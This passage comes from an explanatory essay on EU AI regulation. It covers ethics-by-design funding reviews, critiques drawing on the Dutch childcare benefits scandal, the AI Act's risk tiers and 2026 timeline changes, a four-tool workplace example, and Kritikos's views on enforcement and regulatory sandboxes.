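Two universities might apply for money to develop the loan program. One promises to respect European values. The other describes its decision log, explains how it will test for bias and names the person responsible. Neither has to follow Dainow and Brey, but the second has given the ethics reviewers something to assess and is less likely to face further questions. Dainow and Brey say that if an applicant believes a relevant requirement is technically impossible to meet, the importance of that requirement will be a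 factor in the decision on approval. A principle that is not legally binding can therefore affect whether a project goes ahead.

The pressure works only on people who want the funding, so a bank that pays for its own software never goes through the ethics review. Reviewers also start with a proposal, before the system exists, and someone may use the finished product for something else after the project ends. Dainow and Brey worry about this and ask for safeguards, but a funder has little influence over a project that has spent its grant.

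### Does it protect the person refused?

In *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, the legal scholar Thiago Guimarães Moraes (2026) argues that ethics-by-design cannot replace law, and he lists five weaknesses. Ethical values do not always correspond to fundamental rights, and ethical theories contradict one another. Nobody can enforce ethical norms the way courts enforce laws. No authority can settle an ethical dispute for good, and there is no agreed procedure for weighing values against each other.

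Moraes's test case is a program that helps a public authority decide who receives social benefits. He based it on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality and dual citizenship as signs of possible fraud. Tens of thousands of families fell into severe financial trouble, some lost custody of their children, and the government resigned in January 2021. Moraes accepts that ethics-by-design could have improved such a system through better data selection, tests for discrimination and staff training. But if the authority had put efficiency ahead of fairness, families would have had little recourse beyond informal complaints, politics and the press.

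Moraes prefers "legal protection by design", a concept from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Under this approach, developers build in the features, such as logs and human oversight, that people need to use their legal rights and that authorities need to investigate. Many of these features also appear in Dainow and Brey's task list, but under Hildebrandt's concept an authority can demand them and a court can decide their legal consequences.

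Ethics review only partly addresses the point about enforcement. A project that ignores ethics can lose its funding, which is a stronger sanction than the mild disapproval Moraes has in mind. But the funder imposes that sanction, and it does not give a rejected applicant an explanation, an appeal or compensation.

Kritikos's call for legal duties answers more of the criticism, because he never proposed ethics-by-design as a replacement for law. The rights and liability rules he sought in the same 2019 briefing would give the family in Moraes's example somebody to complain to and a decision on their complaint. He also tied his ethical framework to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which answers much of the objection that ethical values are detached from rights. But his answer is only as strong as his commitment to new law, and he was still asking legislators to consider whether to introduce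 some of these rights.

He has less to offer on conflicts between values. The flexible procedures he wanted in 2018 might help developers notice that a test for bias requires sensitive data that privacy rules forbid them to collect, but he did not say who should decide if the developers cannot agree. Moraes would leave the final decision to regulators and courts, which already have methods for judging whether a limit on a right is proportionate.

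Yet Moraes's own example also supports Kritikos's wish to start early. Bans on discrimination already applied to the Dutch tax authority but did not stop it in time. Developers who followed Dainow and Brey would have had to question the use of nationality before any family lost money. Moraes similarly keeps a complementary role for ethics-by-design because it can help developers identify the principles at stake and match them to their legal obligations.

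## The AI Act: risk levels, binding duties and supervised testing

The benefits authority in Moraes's example could ignore ethics-by-design without breaking any law. The AI Act removes that choice for some uses of AI. It imposes stricter duties on riskier uses, which lawyers call the risk-based approach, and most AI systems fall into the lowest risk class.

### Four levels of risk

In March 2023, when the Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on the text, Kritikos presented the proposal to a University of Crete project on AI in the humanities and social sciences. His slides sorted AI systems into four levels:

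- Unacceptable risk: systems that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights. The EU would ban them.
- High risk: systems that could seriously harm people's interests. They would need careful assessment before they went on sale and throughout their life.
- Limited risk: systems whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine and be able to switch it off easily.
- Minimal risk: everything else. The new rules would not apply.

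The slides describe EU policy without arguing for it, and they simplify it. The final Act requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, but it gives users no general right to switch it off.

There is little signed evidence from 2021 to 2024 of what Kritikos himself thought of the AI Act's risk levels. He plainly welcomed the Act, though this does not show that he endorsed its method of grading risk. In *European Agreement on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) he explained why the political deal was a historic convergence of the EU institutions, and the subtitle of *The European Pact for Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the law "an opportunity that should not go to waste". He also discussed the Act on the podcast hosted by Mema and colleagues.

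His book *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (2023) is more specific. One of its 40 policy options is *Workplace Monitoring Should Be Considered as High-Risk* (2023), by Kritikos and the book's editor, Ron Iphofen. Kritikos was evidently willing to work with risk classes, and he wanted all workplace monitoring classed as high-risk. The book does not assess the finished Act, though. Its introduction calls the Commission's AI proposal "upcoming", so he probably wrote at least that passage before April 2021.

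### What happened to the seven principles

Recital 27 of the Act cites the expert group's seven principles and describes them as non-binding. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose. Courts may use it to interpret the articles, but it creates no duties. Recital 27 states that developers should apply the principles "when possible" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

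Several of the principles also appear in the articles as duties for high-risk systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Principle | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers make it possible for a person to supervise and stop the system; deployers give that job to someone competent |
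| Technical robustness and safety | Providers ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Providers check the quality of their data; the GDPR covers most privacy questions |
| Transparency | Providers supply clear instructions; deployers inform the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers look for bias in their data and try to correct it |
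| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty, only voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Providers keep documentation and build in automatic logs; authorities can investigate and impose fines |

The match is weakest for fairness and well-being. The Act requires a provider to look for bias but doesn't specify which measure of fairness a system must meet, so the lender with two possible tests would still have to choose between them.

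The Act's audit requirements are also weaker than the independent examination Kritikos proposed in 2018. The provider of a loan program or a recruitment tool normally carries out the required assessment itself. This is still stronger than a voluntary audit, because an authority can check the result later and punish a false declaration.

Another gap is the Act's exemption for systems developed solely for scientific research, which, as Μήτρου and colleagues explain, doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. For an EU-funded project, the ethics review may therefore be the main check designed for AI until the system leaves the laboratory.

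### An illustration: four tools in one company

Suppose a call-centre company uses AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, screen CVs, answer applicants' questions and filter spam from the recruitment inbox. Such a company would not be unusual. In an OECD survey cited in *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025), over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff.

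| Tool | Level | Main rule | A question the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Unacceptable | Banned at work, except for medical or safety reasons | How much stress monitoring can safety justify? |
| CV screening | High | The full set of high-risk duties | Which measure of fairness should the company use? |
| Chatbot | Limited | Applicants must know that it is a machine | Should they be able to reach a person? |
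| Spam filter | Minimal | No high-risk or disclosure duties | Who checks for lost applications? |

The company has to stop using the emotion tool on its staff. Marassi (2025) recounts in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two days after the ban took effect, the Commission approved draft guidelines on how to interpret it. These guidelines are non-binding soft law that helps companies understand a binding rule.

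The ban covers tools that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails falls outside it, though the company may face high-risk duties if it uses the results to evaluate staff. The ban also doesn't protect the customers employees speak to by phone. A manager who checks only whether a tool is legal could choose one that employees find as intrusive as a banned one.

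The CV tool is high-risk because it filters job applications. Its provider must document it, test it and make human supervision possible. The company, as deployer, must assign a competent supervisor, keep the logs and tell applicants it uses the system. The Act's right to an explanation covers rejected job applicants as well as refused borrowers.

But the Act makes exceptions for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk. Yusifli examines these exceptions in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that profiles applicants can't, so a tool that ranks candidates by their likely performance stays high-risk.

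The risk level depends on the use as well as the technology. If the company let its chatbot score applicants' answers, the chatbot would become a recruitment tool with the heavier duties. A minimal-risk tool can still do harm. A spam filter that discards messages from unfamiliar foreign addresses could block an application before any person or recruitment tool has read the CV. Discrimination law might help the applicant, but only if they found out what had happened. Ethics-by-design is useful here because its questions apply to the spam filter too.

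### Which rules apply in December 2026

The company does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties for its CV tool. In November 2025, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* reported that the Commission wanted to postpone them by more than a year. In May 2026, the Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act.

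| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans, including emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
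| Two further bans | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties in areas such as employment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The first five rows therefore apply now. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms the two dates in December 2026 and the new date for listed high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the new bans include one on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new deadline for sandboxes.

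The delay leaves applicants with weaker protection for another year, though the GDPR and the bans on discrimination still apply to the CV tool. In Greece, Law 4961/2022 also requires employers to tell workers and applicants about AI that affects hiring, evaluation or working conditions, and the labour inspectorate has already issued its first decision on AI at work, as Μήτρου and colleagues note.

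In January, before the postponement, Kritikos forecast that explainability would become a regulatory requirement in 2026. The Act's high-risk transparency duties will now apply to loan decisions from the end of 2027.

### Kritikos on turning ethics into law

A month before the political deal on the Act, Kritikos was more worried about who would enforce the rules than about their content. In *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ante portas*, a Greek newspaper article that reuses the title of his 2019 briefing, Kritikos (2023) found the supervision of AI in public administration inadequate because many oversight bodies lacked staff and expertise. He asked how citizens could trust a state that relied on automated findings that no independent experts had checked for accuracy and impartiality. He wanted stronger independent authorities and constant human oversight.

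In February 2024, the EU had just proposed to let start-ups train AI on its supercomputers if they followed European ethical standards. In *Ευκαιρία για υπεύθυνη καινοτομία made in Greece;* ("An opportunity for responsible innovation made in Greece?"), Kritikos (2024) advised Greek companies to develop methods for making AI transparent, fair and impartial. He argued that demand for these methods would grow because certain ethical standards would soon be legally binding.

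He didn't name the AI Act, but its negotiators had agreed on the text two months earlier, so he very likely had it in mind. The prediction was right in substance, since the Act turned parts of several principles into duties, but "soon" was optimistic. His commercial argument is still useful because it gives a company a reason to start work before the duty applies.

Kritikos's most enthusiastic article about binding rules is *Κάν' το όπως η Ιταλία* (2025) ("Do it like Italy"), on Italy's national AI law. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but governments still have to appoint authorities and may add rules on matters that the Act leaves to them. He praised Italy for acting early, after a long consultation, and for treating the law as more than a formality. Under the Italian law, judges and doctors may not delegate decisions to AI, employers have to tell workers when they use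 it, and an observatory will monitor the use of AI at work.

He called the prison sentences of up to five years for malicious use one of the law's most innovative features, and wrote that the use of AI had never before had a criminal dimension. That claim is too strong, because Britain had already made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes. The five-year maximum is aimed at people who cause harm by spreading deceptive AI-generated content, and would not apply to an employer for using a biased CV tool.

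A better example for workers is the case of the delivery company Foodinho, which Italy's data protection authority fined €5 million without needing the AI Act's high-risk rules. Kritikos thought the case set a strong precedent for workers' rights across Europe.

Kritikos is credited with one section of the July 2026 study by Μήτρου and colleagues, published by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis. That section, on a new national policy for AI research and innovation, contains his demands for independent oversight bodies and for audits of Pharos. The rest of the study is not evidence of his views. This includes a section whose title calls for a regulatory framework "and not only" ethical principles, which sounds like Kritikos but was written by Lilian Mitrou, the study's coordinator.

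### Is a law about risk enough?

The legal scholar Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, thinks the EU gave too much weight to managing risk and too little to principles written specifically for AI. He sees the Act as a compromise like earlier laws on new technology. In the early industrial age and the early years of the internet, legislators tolerated some harm in the hope of future benefits, then tightened the rules once the technology had matured.

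He worries that without core principles the Act could end up covering only safety and security. A community may object to having a machine judge job applicants even if the CV tool is accurate, secure and well documented. Mantelero would have preferred a broader approach that took into account whether an AI system was acceptable to the people who had to live with it.

Much of his chapter draws on material from before September 2023, when the Act's text was not yet final. The later negotiations did little to address his objection. The Parliament had proposed an article of general principles for all AI systems, but the final Act omits it and leaves the seven principles in recital 27.

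Putting the principles in an article of the Act would not have solved everything. Mantelero himself finds many proposed principles vague and says they overlap with existing law. If the lender were told only to "be fair", for example, it would not know which test to use.

He is more persuasive on impact assessments that deal specifically with fundamental rights. He considers them crucial in a risk-based law and wants a clear, lean method that combines expert judgement with participation by the people affected. Under the Act, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out such an assessment for most listed high-risk uses. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do so too. The bank would therefore have to do one, but the call-centre company would not, even though its CV tool can keep somebody from getting a job.

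Kritikos has not answered this criticism directly, but some of his work is consistent with it. In 2019 he wanted an ethical framework based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights alongside the law. Many of the options in *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* also do not depend on a system's risk class. For example, employers would have to consult workers' representatives before introducing new forms of monitoring, because individual rights are not enough when an employee faces a pervasive and complex technology alone. This would give affected people some of the influence that Mantelero wants for them.

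In *Το ελληνικό επιχειρείν στην εποχή του Apply AI* ("Greek business in the era of Apply AI", November 2025), Kritikos urged the Greek government to listen to concerns that AI's ethical and social effects had not been fully assessed. He also mentioned the "still undefined" architecture for assessing risk. The concerns were other people's, but he evidently thought them reasonable, and they are close to Mantelero's complaint about missing methods. Two and a half years earlier, his slides had listed the search for new ways to assess risk as a regulatory challenge.

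Kritikos wanted to place workplace monitoring within the risk-based approach, and should not be counted as an opponent of it. In 2018 he distrusted any fixed ranking of principles. His writing is consistent with a law that grades risks and is backed by rights that apply at every level of risk.

### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. The two agree on a plan, the authority warns the company about legal problems as they appear, and at the end the company receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. The maker of the CV tool could discover a biased data set in a sandbox before any real applicant lost a job because of it.

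Kritikos gave his fullest account of sandboxes on 28 July 2026, after Greece had passed a law to apply the AI Act and set up its first national AI sandbox. He called the sandbox a tool of prevention and insisted that it neither exempts anyone from the law nor relaxes the rules. He wanted companies and authorities to find technical, legal and ethical risks early, so that systems comply with the AI Act and the GDPR from the design stage.

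A company in a sandbox remains liable for damage to other people. But if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaching the AI Act. The company gets this relief in return for being supervised, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if the authority supervises it closely.

Kritikos knew from financial regulation, where sandboxes began, how they can go wrong. In Britain, critics complained that smaller firms had limited access and that selection was opaque. In Singapore, some companies used the sandbox mainly for publicity, which led to stricter conditions for taking part. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which powerful firms gain too much influence over their supervisors, and of the "sandbox exit problem", in which a company struggles to move from the protected test to the real market.

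He proposed keeping sandboxes the exception and insisting on transparency, data protection, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights and specialised staff for the authorities. Without these safeguards, sandboxes could become a privileged space for a few strong players or "innovation theatre" that does little to make AI safer. He gave no figures for how often this had happened, but the risk is easy to see because a company can advertise its place in a sandbox even if the tests didn't change its product.

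Staffing may be the hardest condition to meet in Greece. Law 5321/2026 makes the data protection authority the main supervisor for banned practices, listed high-risk systems and transparency duties, according to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026). The authority will need staff who can examine a hiring tool or a credit model as well as a privacy notice. Kritikos complained in 2023 that many oversight bodies were short of this expertise.
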